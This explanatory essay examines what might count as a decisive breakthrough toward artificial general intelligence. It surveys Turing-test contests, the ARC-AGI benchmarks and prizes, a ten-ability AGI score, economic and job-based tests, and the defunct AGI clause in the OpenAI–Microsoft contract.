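# What would count as a decisive breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence, and why experts disagree about its form

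## What "decisive breakthrough" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can do. A single system could draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program, plan a journey and learn an unfamiliar card game from its rules. For most of the field's history, researchers built narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers would have had to reprogram much of it before it could do anything but play chess.

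In the 1950s, decades before the term AGI became popular, the founders of AI research hoped to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Most of their successors moved to narrower problems when this turned out to be very hard. By the 1990s, during one of the slumps in funding and confidence known as AI winters, this ambition had become slightly embarrassing. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who held on to it, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that people took anyone who talked about "real thinking machines" for "a nutcase". According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel popularized the term AGI in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind.

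The term now influences trillions of dollars of investment, and people no longer agree on what it means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say AGI today mean something far above human ability, or even a conscious machine. He prefers to separate generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first AI systems that could converse were clumsy, but he considers them AGI because they would attempt almost any subject, a position he took in a 2023 essay with the computer scientist Peter Norvig.

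Defining AGI as roughly human competence across roughly the whole human range sets a higher bar than Agüera y Arcas does, but a lower one than people who use the term to mean superintelligence. People can still disagree widely about what counts as "roughly". When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was close, people argued about what "AGI" means as well as about the model itself.

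Astra and its competitors are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, correcting the parameters slightly after each guess. Then they train it further to follow instructions, to reason and to use tools such as a calculator or a web search. Predicting words sounds like a party game. But a network that can predict the next line of a chemistry answer needs some grip on chemistry, and this is why Agüera y Arcas thinks that language, once a machine has mastered it, opens the way to everything else. (In people it doesn't work like that: some patients with brain damage lose their language and can still do mathematics or play chess.)

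Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, data and parameters while keeping broadly the same method. Much of the disagreement about AGI is about how far scaling can go. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet, and should learn better than people do from far less reading.

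Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum, so researchers can no longer use it to tell those systems apart. The most famous test of machine intelligence, which Alan Turing proposed before any of these benchmarks existed, requires a machine to pass for a person in written conversation. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* says that test is defunct and calls for a new one.

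### Discovery, measured achievement, demonstration

People use the word "breakthrough" for at least three things. A discovery is a new scientific or engineering idea that makes further progress possible. A system makes a measured achievement when it reaches a score or wins a contest that no earlier system could. A public demonstration is an event that changes what outsiders believe and what they are willing to pay for. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov was a measured achievement and a public demonstration at once, which is probably one reason people confuse the two, but they can also come years apart.

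In 2017 researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the architecture (or design of the model's computation) on which developers build today's LLMs. Most earlier language networks processed a passage one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer processes the words of a training passage together, and for each word it computes how much weight to give to the others around it. This lets a company spread the calculations over a very large number of chips, so the discovery removed a practical limit on the size of network that anyone could sensibly train. The paper also reported a measured achievement, better scores on standard translation tests, but hardly anyone outside the field noticed either the discovery or the scores.

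Five years later, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web. The T in its name stands for transformer. Specialists had been using GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model of the same family, since 2020, so the basic idea was familiar to them. The change was that anyone could now type in a question and read the answer. Within two months, Fortune (2023) was suggesting that ChatGPT's success might be AI's "Netscape Navigator moment", after the browser that brought much of the public onto the web in the 1990s, and investment followed the attention.

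Some of that five-year gap may have had little to do with technology. Google's researchers had the idea, and Fortune suggested why Google might have held back from releasing a product like ChatGPT. About 60% of its revenue came from search, which a good chatbot could undercut, and it also had to worry about regulators and the effects on society. If Fortune's guesses about Google's motives are anywhere near right, the date of a demonstration depends partly on which company has the least to lose by giving one, and outsiders who count from that date will misjudge how fast the research is moving. *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal*, a New Atlantis essay written after about a year of public excitement over chatbots, still calls the transformer a "new" paradigm, although researchers had known about it for years.

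A demonstration can also impress people when the system behind it is very simple. Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, the first chatbot, in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own statements back into questions, yet some users confided in it. Weizenbaum became one of the field's harshest critics, and his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* is the source of what The New Atlantis calls the man-behind-the-curtain critique, the suspicion that the machine's apparent mind is a trick. The New Atlantis essay argues that transformer-based systems seem to escape some of the main objections of this kind. That may well be true, but a person has to examine how the systems work to find out, because the number of people they impress doesn't settle the question.

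### The AGI Sputnik moment

The decisive event might be a demonstration, called a "Sputnik moment" after the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Rocket engineers already had good reason to think they could reach orbit, but the public mostly thought of spaceflight as science fiction. After the launch, the United States and the Soviet Union began to compete in earnest, and both governments funded space projects over the long term.

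Goertzel wanted something like this for AGI. He coined the phrase in a 2011 interview, according to the entry *AGI Sputnik Moment* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The entry doesn't identify the interview, but it may be "Seeking the Sputnik of AGI", a conversation between Goertzel and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that is on the entry's reading list.

The definition is better documented, because Goertzel published it the following year. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) discuss whether governments could ban AGI research, and use the term "AGI Sputnik moment" to mark the point after which a ban would look very different. They define it as an advance in technology that makes it "broadly evident", to ordinary people as well as policy makers, that useful AGI at the human level could arrive fairly soon.

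On this definition, the achievement only has to make AGI look near; it doesn't have to be AGI. Sputnik, for example, did little more than circle the Earth and transmit a radio signal, but it made much of later spaceflight look near. The definition also doesn't require researchers to change their minds. In the wiki's version, the project gives an impressive demonstration "of AGI" itself and convinces the general public and private entities. Taken literally, the wiki's wording requires a much more capable machine than the 2012 paper's definition does.

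Goertzel and Pitt had some reason to define their milestone by its effect on an audience rather than by scores. They report that a dozen AGI experts had recently held a workshop, largely to devise tests that would separate narrow AI from real partial progress toward AGI, and had reached no definitive conclusion. The experts recommended a looser approach, in which someone weighs the results of several rigorous evaluations from quite different settings. An earlier workshop on a similar theme, with US Navy research funding, had made even less progress. If specialists can't agree on a test, public recognition of a breakthrough starts to look like a usable criterion, though the public's reaction to ELIZA is a reason to be wary of it.

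Goertzel also hoped that a striking demonstration would bring in money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. According to LessWrong, he predicted that if such a demonstration came soon, the investment that followed would put the computer-science approach to AGI ahead of rivals such as brain simulation. The demonstration would then affect both how soon AGI arrived and which method produced it. In 2013 he tried to crowdfund a robot that was to have roughly a child's intelligence. This was a sensible choice for a demonstration because most adults have a fair idea of what a small child can do, and can judge whether a robot can do it without knowing anything about AI.

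ChatGPT had the audience and drew the investment expected of an AGI Sputnik moment, but Goertzel, who coined the term, was not persuaded that AGI was near. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), he called LLMs "a genuine black swan event", meaning a rare shock that few people saw coming, in AI and in the wider economy and culture. He also argued that they required quite different policies from those society would need if "a more credible approximation to human-level AGI" were at hand. In his newsletter, he wrote of ChatGPT's "limitations and non-AGI-ness". He had just seen one such limitation in a transcript somebody posted, in which ChatGPT wrongly described him as a co-founder of OpenAI.

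Whether ChatGPT was a decisive breakthrough under the 2012 definition depends on what "evident" means. If it is enough that the public and policy makers came to believe that AGI was on its way, there is a strong case that ChatGPT qualifies. If something can be evident only when it is true, nobody will be able to say that any development qualifies until AGI has either arrived or failed to arrive.

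### What would make an event decisive

An event could be decisive because it changes what experts believe, redirects money and effort, or removes the last obstacle to AGI. One event may do only one of these. ChatGPT redirected a great deal of money but barely changed Goertzel's view of AGI. The transformer removed an obstacle but didn't change what people outside the field were doing.

It is hard to change all the experts' minds at once because they are looking for different things. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came with language, so for him no later event can be decisive. Goertzel, who has been using Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A higher score on the same sort of task would presumably not impress him much, but something he saw as real invention might.

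Nobody can recognize the removal of the last obstacle to AGI when it happens, because nobody can yet know that no others remain. Goertzel and Pitt allowed for this when they wrote that an AGI Sputnik moment might prove "largely illusory" if the path from there to full human-level AGI ran into severe technical bottlenecks. In that case, the public would be convinced and funding would increase, but the hard part would still be ahead. Even after the real Sputnik, with two superpowers spending heavily, it took almost twelve years to land a person on the Moon.

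One kind of decisiveness can lead to another, in no fixed order. With the transformer, the discovery came first and made the demonstration possible. Goertzel was counting on the reverse, that a demonstration would attract funding for the research still missing. A public demonstration could therefore result from a discovery already made or start the search for one, which matters to anyone watching for signs of AGI.

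Researchers disagree about what would count as a decisive breakthrough. Some would accept a system that passes a test or wins a prize, provided the conditions were set beforehand. Others would accept a product that does most of the work people are now paid to do. Some expect no single breakthrough, because they think scaling and many ordinary improvements will be enough. Their opponents think today's systems lack some mechanism that someone must discover before anything else will count. Others argue that many groups should explore different approaches at the same time, because nobody knows which will work.

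## The view that a test or prize competition would show it

If people agree on a test before any machine can pass it, they will have less to argue about when one does. Anyone can read the conditions beforehand, and a hobbyist can enter as well as a large company. People who accepted the conditions will also find it awkward to reject the test after losing. A demonstration has none of these advantages. It can win over an audience that doesn't know how the machine works, as ELIZA did, and no one sets a standard for success in advance.

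The hard part is choosing the test, and people have been trying since 1950.

### Passing for a person

In the test Turing proposed that year, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Conversation looked like a broad examination, because an interrogator could bring up chess or poetry without warning. But Turing didn't settle who the interrogators should be or how much they should know, which turned out to matter a lot.

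Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, set up an annual contest along these lines in 1990. Each year, the most humanlike program won a few thousand dollars ($2,000 at first). Loebner also offered two larger, one-time prizes. A program would win $25,000 if judges couldn't tell it from a real person, and $100,000 if they still couldn't in a test that included pictures and sound as well as text. He planned to end the contest when somebody won the $100,000. Nobody won either of the larger prizes, and the contest was defunct by 2020.

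Many experts scorned the Loebner Prize. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, called it a publicity stunt and offered a mock prize to anyone who could stop it. In the early years each entrant could choose a single topic, and the first winner, Joseph Weintraub, chose "whimsical conversation", which suits a program whose replies don't always follow from the question. In 2008 a program called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges, just short of the traditional 30% pass mark. The prize went to the best entrant each year even when the field was weak. This probably encouraged entrants to polish their tricks, because they couldn't build a program with real understanding within a year.

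The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor tried to write a stricter test. They have a $20,000 bet, with the proceeds going to charity, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil, who thinks one will, published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). In each trial, three judges interview the computer and three people by instant message. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four candidates, for a total of 24 hours of questioning. The judges must not know the people they interview, and every candidate may invent a life story.

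The computer has to persuade at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three human candidates. If the judges rank the computer 2, 3 and 4, for example, its median is 3, and it meets this second requirement if at least two of the people have medians of 3 or lower.

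A session has at least three trials, but Kurzweil's text doesn't specify how many the computer must win. A committee of three, with one member for each side and a third whom those two choose, has to settle such details. Kurzweil and Kapor can also agree to change rules that prove unfair, inconsistent or impossible to carry out.

The strictness has been useful at least once. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was in the news for passing a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript of his conversation with it and predicted a long period of dubious claims. He did so even though he could have welcomed the result as a sign that he was winning. In August 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance of winning.

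By then AI systems had passed a much shorter test. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two controlled experiments, and the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a third. For the first two, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other, and five minutes to decide which was which. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the AI as the human half the time, so a system chosen that often counted as indistinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could spot an easy case.

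Over 1,023 games, interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% and ELIZA 23%. In the third experiment, which used 15-minute conversations, they chose the newer GPT-5 in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

This is a clear pass on the usual reading of Turing's test, but it did little to settle the argument about AGI, and Jones and Bergen give most of the reasons. The successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa only some background about the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, the rates fell to 36% and 38%. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12%. Those who took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity were usually right,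 so a knowledgeable machine does better by hiding what it knows. Some judged ELIZA to be the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Jones and Bergen don't think that simple tricks explain everything, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a person who was also trying to seem human. That seems right. Kurzweil can also fairly answer that five or fifteen minutes with a student is very different from two hours with a judge chosen for the test, and he still thinks the test is the right one ["with the right rules"]. But a longer conversation would still reward imitation, and someone who thinks LLMs lack an essential ability would want that ability tested directly.

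### Learning something new with little practice

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks the field made a more basic mistake by testing skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a particular task by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data, so the score reflects what the developer supplied. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little built-in knowledge and training data a system needs to become good at something new.

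In simplified form his formula is:

intelligence ≈ the average, over all tasks in scope, of: difficulty of generalization ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The scope is the range of tasks used to judge the system. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts a task, and experience is the practice it gets on the task. Difficulty of generalization is how far the task goes beyond that practice. Chollet measures these quantities with algorithmic information theory, in which the information in something is roughly the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it.

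Suppose two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game whose difficulty of generalization is 12, in made-up units. The first started with 2 units of prior knowledge and needed 4 of practice, so its score is 12 ÷ (2 + 4) = 2. The second started with the same knowledge but needed 46 units of practice, so its score is 12 ÷ (2 + 46) = 0.25. Someone watching them play would see no difference, but on Chollet's account the first is eight times as intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) roughly takes the position that this efficiency at learning is an important part of intelligence, but not all of it.

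Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARCLE* (2024), which describes software for training systems on ARC, explains the format. The solver sees two to five worked examples, each a pair of colored grids, then a new grid for which it must produce the partner. A puzzle might have three examples in which the first grid shows green outlines on a black background and the second shows the same outlines filled with yellow. One outline in the second example has a gap, and its inside stays black. The test grid is larger and has five outlines, two of them broken. Most people would quickly see that only closed shapes get filled. A program that has learned something like "put yellow next to green" will fill the broken ones too.

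The puzzles use no words and little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, shapes and inside or outside, yet computers did poorly on them for a long time. The history in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) begins with a 2020 contest that drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by having a computer search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a team reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its parameters while working on a puzzle. OpenAI's o1 and o3, LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering, came next. The foundation, which Chollet cofounded, claims that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to show precisely when this kind of reasoning arrived. If so, the test did detect a real change in what machines could do. But the foundation did not count nearly saturating the test as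 AGI.

The foundation had released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles have the same format as those in the first version but need more steps, and people spend about 300 seconds on each, compared with 30 before. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best systems scored 3% in May 2025, which the foundation regards as little better than noise.

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. A player might press a key, see a block slide sideways, and have to work out what the block is for. The game waits between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

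Scoring depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a person. The foundation has ten members of the public try each game. For each level, it ranks those who finished by the number of actions they used and takes someone near the middle, such as the third of five. The system's score for the level is then:

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 scores 100%. One that needs 20 scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%, and one that needs 40 scores about 6%. In official runs the foundation stops the system at five times the human median, here roughly 50 actions, where a win would score only 4%. A system that beats the human figure can score up to 115% according to the foundation's explanation, although the printed formula also squares the cap, which would allow about 132%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game,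 a system that matched the human figure on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 1/15 + 2/15 + 3/15 = 40%.

The score counts only moves in the game, however, so a system can compute for as long as it likes between them, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out. This fits awkwardly with a definition of intelligence as efficiency, because a system that uses a great deal of money on each move can get the same score as a person who thinks for a few seconds. The foundation partly addresses this by plotting cost alongside score on its leaderboard.

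The claim that humans solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would finish them all, because the foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished it. Still, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored only 0.50%, though GPT-6 Astra did far better six months later.

### What it takes to win the money

The same foundation runs the ARC Prize, an annual competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. In 2024 and 2025 it offered a grand prize for reaching 85% on a private set of puzzles within Kaggle's limits on computing. Nobody won it in either year, so the foundation gave out only its smaller awards. The leading team in 2025, NVIDIA's NVARC, scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

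The ARC Prize pool for 2026 is $2 million. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible entry to score 100%, and carries the money over to the next year if nobody does. Another $150,000 is guaranteed, half for the best final scores and half for teams that lead at two earlier dates and publish their methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers a further $700,000, including a grand prize of $275,000, and keeps the 85% target. ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* offers the remaining $450,000 for papers, which don't need a high score because the prize is meant to reward ideas.

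Because 2026 is the final year for ARC-AGI-2, the foundation has promised its grand prize to the best team, and it plans to announce the results on December 4. The winner may well score nowhere near 85%, so anyone who treats winning the prize as the decisive event would have to check how well the winner did.

ARC Prize also requires entrants to release their solutions as open source before they get an official score on the private tasks. It cuts off internet access during the evaluation, so an entry can't use GPT or Claude, which run on their owners' computers. These conditions make sense for a foundation that wants to spread new ideas, but they mean that a company could match people on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard with a secret model and a huge computing budget, and the $700,000 prize would still be available to anyone who could do it with public code on modest hardware.

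### Ten abilities in one number

Chollet's tests leave out most of what people know and can do. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) try to cover all of it. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from human test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities. They score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and 100% means AGI.

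| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

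The total more than doubled between the two models while the score for storing new long-term memories stayed at zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes this kind of total, arguing that adding up the scores treats the abilities as if one could make up for another. Suppose a later model gets full marks for nine abilities but still can't store new long-term memories. Its total is 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. A model that gets nine-tenths of the marks for every ability also totals 90%. But the first model couldn't remember the previous day's work, which would make it useless for many jobs. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores (each as a fraction of full marks) and takes the tenth root, separates the two models by giving 0% for the first and 90% for the second.

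The problem disappears at 100%, because a model can only get there with full marks for everything. The score therefore still works as a definition of AGI. It is a much weaker measure of how much is left to do, since the last 10% could be a few small gaps or one that nobody knows how to close. The most recent model Hendrycks and colleagues scored was GPT-5, so their table can't show whether Astra and its competitors have improved on the zero.

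The score and the ARC benchmarks can also give conflicting results for the same machine. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, a system can beat an educated adult on tasks that need a lot of knowledge and remain near the bottom on ARC's unfamiliar ones. The paper also criticizes both definitions for not making clear whether doing well on assigned tasks is enough or whether an AGI must set its own goals. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this because players have to find out what the goal of a game is, but trying to win is already a goal of a sort.

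### Building toward the test

Once a test becomes famous, developers have an incentive to train for it. Keeping the questions secret prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on similar questions. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could work with the first two versions of its ARC test. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train the next model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the hidden puzzles would hardly be new to the model.

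The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers without mentioning ARC or colors, yet the model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which matches ARC's color code. This is good evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but weaker evidence of deliberate training, because ARC puzzles had been on the web for years. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned the rule well enough to use it on closely related problems.

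The designers responded by making the hidden tasks less like the public ones. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which mainly show the format. Another 55 are used to test companies' models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks, and the foundation guards a further 55 for the competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

The foundation also tested how much special preparation could raise scores. It hired researchers to build a harness, the software around a model during a test, using three of the public games, and then tested the results on games they hadn't seen. On a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the score was 0% with or without it. The foundation concluded that success with a harness built for these games did not show general ability, and its official leaderboard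 gives every model the same short prompt and no special harness. But the rise to 97.1% also means that a score of zero may understate a model's ability because of how it was set up to play.

Writing new versions keeps the test hard but weakens some of its original appeal. The conditions of ARC-AGI-1 were public and fixed, but by the time systems came close to meeting them, the foundation had already moved on to harder ones. It openly calls the gap between AI and people a moving target, and a skeptic could say it is moving the goalposts. The better defense is that each version tests for something people can do and machines can't, so a low score proves that a gap exists, while a high score proves only that this particular gap has closed.

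The foundation designs every version to be easy for people and hard for AI. If it keeps to that rule, the series will end when nobody can think of such a task. That would be stronger evidence of AGI than any single score, but it would be very hard to say when it had happened.

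## The view that a product or its economic effect would show it

Some people expect to recognize AGI by its effect on the economy, through a product that does a large share of paid work or earns an unusually large amount of money. Their reason is that benchmark designers have to keep inventing tasks that machines can't do yet, while employers and customers already pay people to do an enormous number of tasks.

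Paid work is a good test partly because it is much more varied than any exam, and so harder to prepare for. A developer can train a model on millions of ARC-style puzzles, but would struggle to do the same for architecture, bookkeeping and wedding planning all at once, and anyone who managed it would have built something rather like an AGI anyway. Clients can also decide whether work is worth paying for without a theory of intelligence, and they have more reason to judge carefully than an interrogator in a five-minute Turing test, because a client who accepts a bad floor plan may end up with a door that doesn't open.

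### Jobs as the measure

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. To pass, machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs they did acceptably. In lecture slides on the test, Nilsson lists sample jobs such as receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. An LLM without a body can't clean a hotel room, so the test covers much more than cognitive tasks. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls it even more demanding than Goertzel's test, in which a robot enrolls at a university, takes classes and earns a degree.

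OpenAI's 2018 Charter takes a similar line, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition comes with no method of measurement, and people could count "most" in several ways, such as by number of projects or by their value. Suppose an economy consists of ten projects, nine worth $200 each and one worth $10,000. A system that can do only the nine small ones does 90% of the projects but only about 15% of the work by value ($1,800 of $11,800). The definition also leaves open whether physical work counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses vaguer wording, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't refer to work.

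### Making money

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million with a single business. According to Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*, the AI would have to research an opportunity in online retail, produce blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer and sell the product.

Suleyman meant this test to measure what he calls artificial capable intelligence, programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with little human help. He did not mean it as a test of AGI, which he considered a distant goal. In an MIT Technology Review column that Information Age quotes, he wrote that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such". He also predicted that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing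 test*. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft's AI division, still described the test as the next big milestone on the way to AGI.

A single success could easily be luck. Suppose an incompetent agent has a 1% chance of producing a bestselling product, and a hundred such agents try independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and everybody would hear about the success rather than the failures. A fair test would fix the number of attempts beforehand and count the failures.

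In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted a looser standard, which an AI agent would meet by building a billion-dollar business, even if the business didn't last. It is looser than Suleyman's million-dollar standard despite the larger sum, because an app can be valued at a billion dollars during a craze and be worth almost nothing a few months later. An agent that met Huang's standard would have shown that it could start a business, but it might still be unable to run one in the second year, after the novelty has gone and when problems such as late suppliers arise.

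In November 2026, Ethan Mollick set a more modest task in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are planning, before the projects go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and wrote a marketing plan. The preparation is impressive, but Mollick was writing about a new model, far too early to know whether the business would earn $20,000 in a year, which is what a test of this kind measures. He calls the model "almost" AGI, using a definition that he notes excludes most actual jobs.

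### A definition in a contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended, at least on paper, on what counted as AGI. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and the two companies agreed that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The Charter's definition was much too loose to determine when that had happened. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. According to the report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI under that agreement only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

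That figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, not from the study of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, largely from advertising, and hardly anyone took this as a sign that its search engine was an AGI.

The two companies also wanted different answers. OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely (Fortune, 2025). One argument for the arrangement is that a partner with billions at stake will examine any such claim very carefully, probably more carefully than a panel of volunteers would. But Microsoft would only have been checking whether OpenAI had met the terms of the contract, which the two companies could set however they liked.

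OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms twice. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so a declaration mattered less than before. It would still have ended Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some exclusive rights.

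The second change came on April 27, 2026. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and OpenAI (2026) describes these payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the expert panel. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, neither the payments nor the license now depends on AGI. OpenAI published new principles at about the same time, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as less focused on future AGI than the Charter was.

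A ruling by the panel would have been the closest thing to an official verdict on AGI. The two companies had strong reasons to settle the question, but they found it easier to remove it from the contract.

### Giving AI the work directly

Researchers can also give AI systems paid work and see whether the results are good enough. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project has a written brief, any files the worker needs, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

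In one project, the client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone instead of its emerald-cut (rectangular) one. The AI gets a photograph and a table of specifications. It has to produce a new 3D model of the ring, with photorealistic pictures in rose gold and yellow gold.

Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish, so they asked for an overall judgment instead. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Scale AI, one of the two organizations behind the index, reports on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* scores page that three evaluators vote on each project, with 94.4% agreement.

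At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or 6 of 240 projects. Many failures were crude, such as videos that stopped too early or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best rate at 15.8%, or about 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

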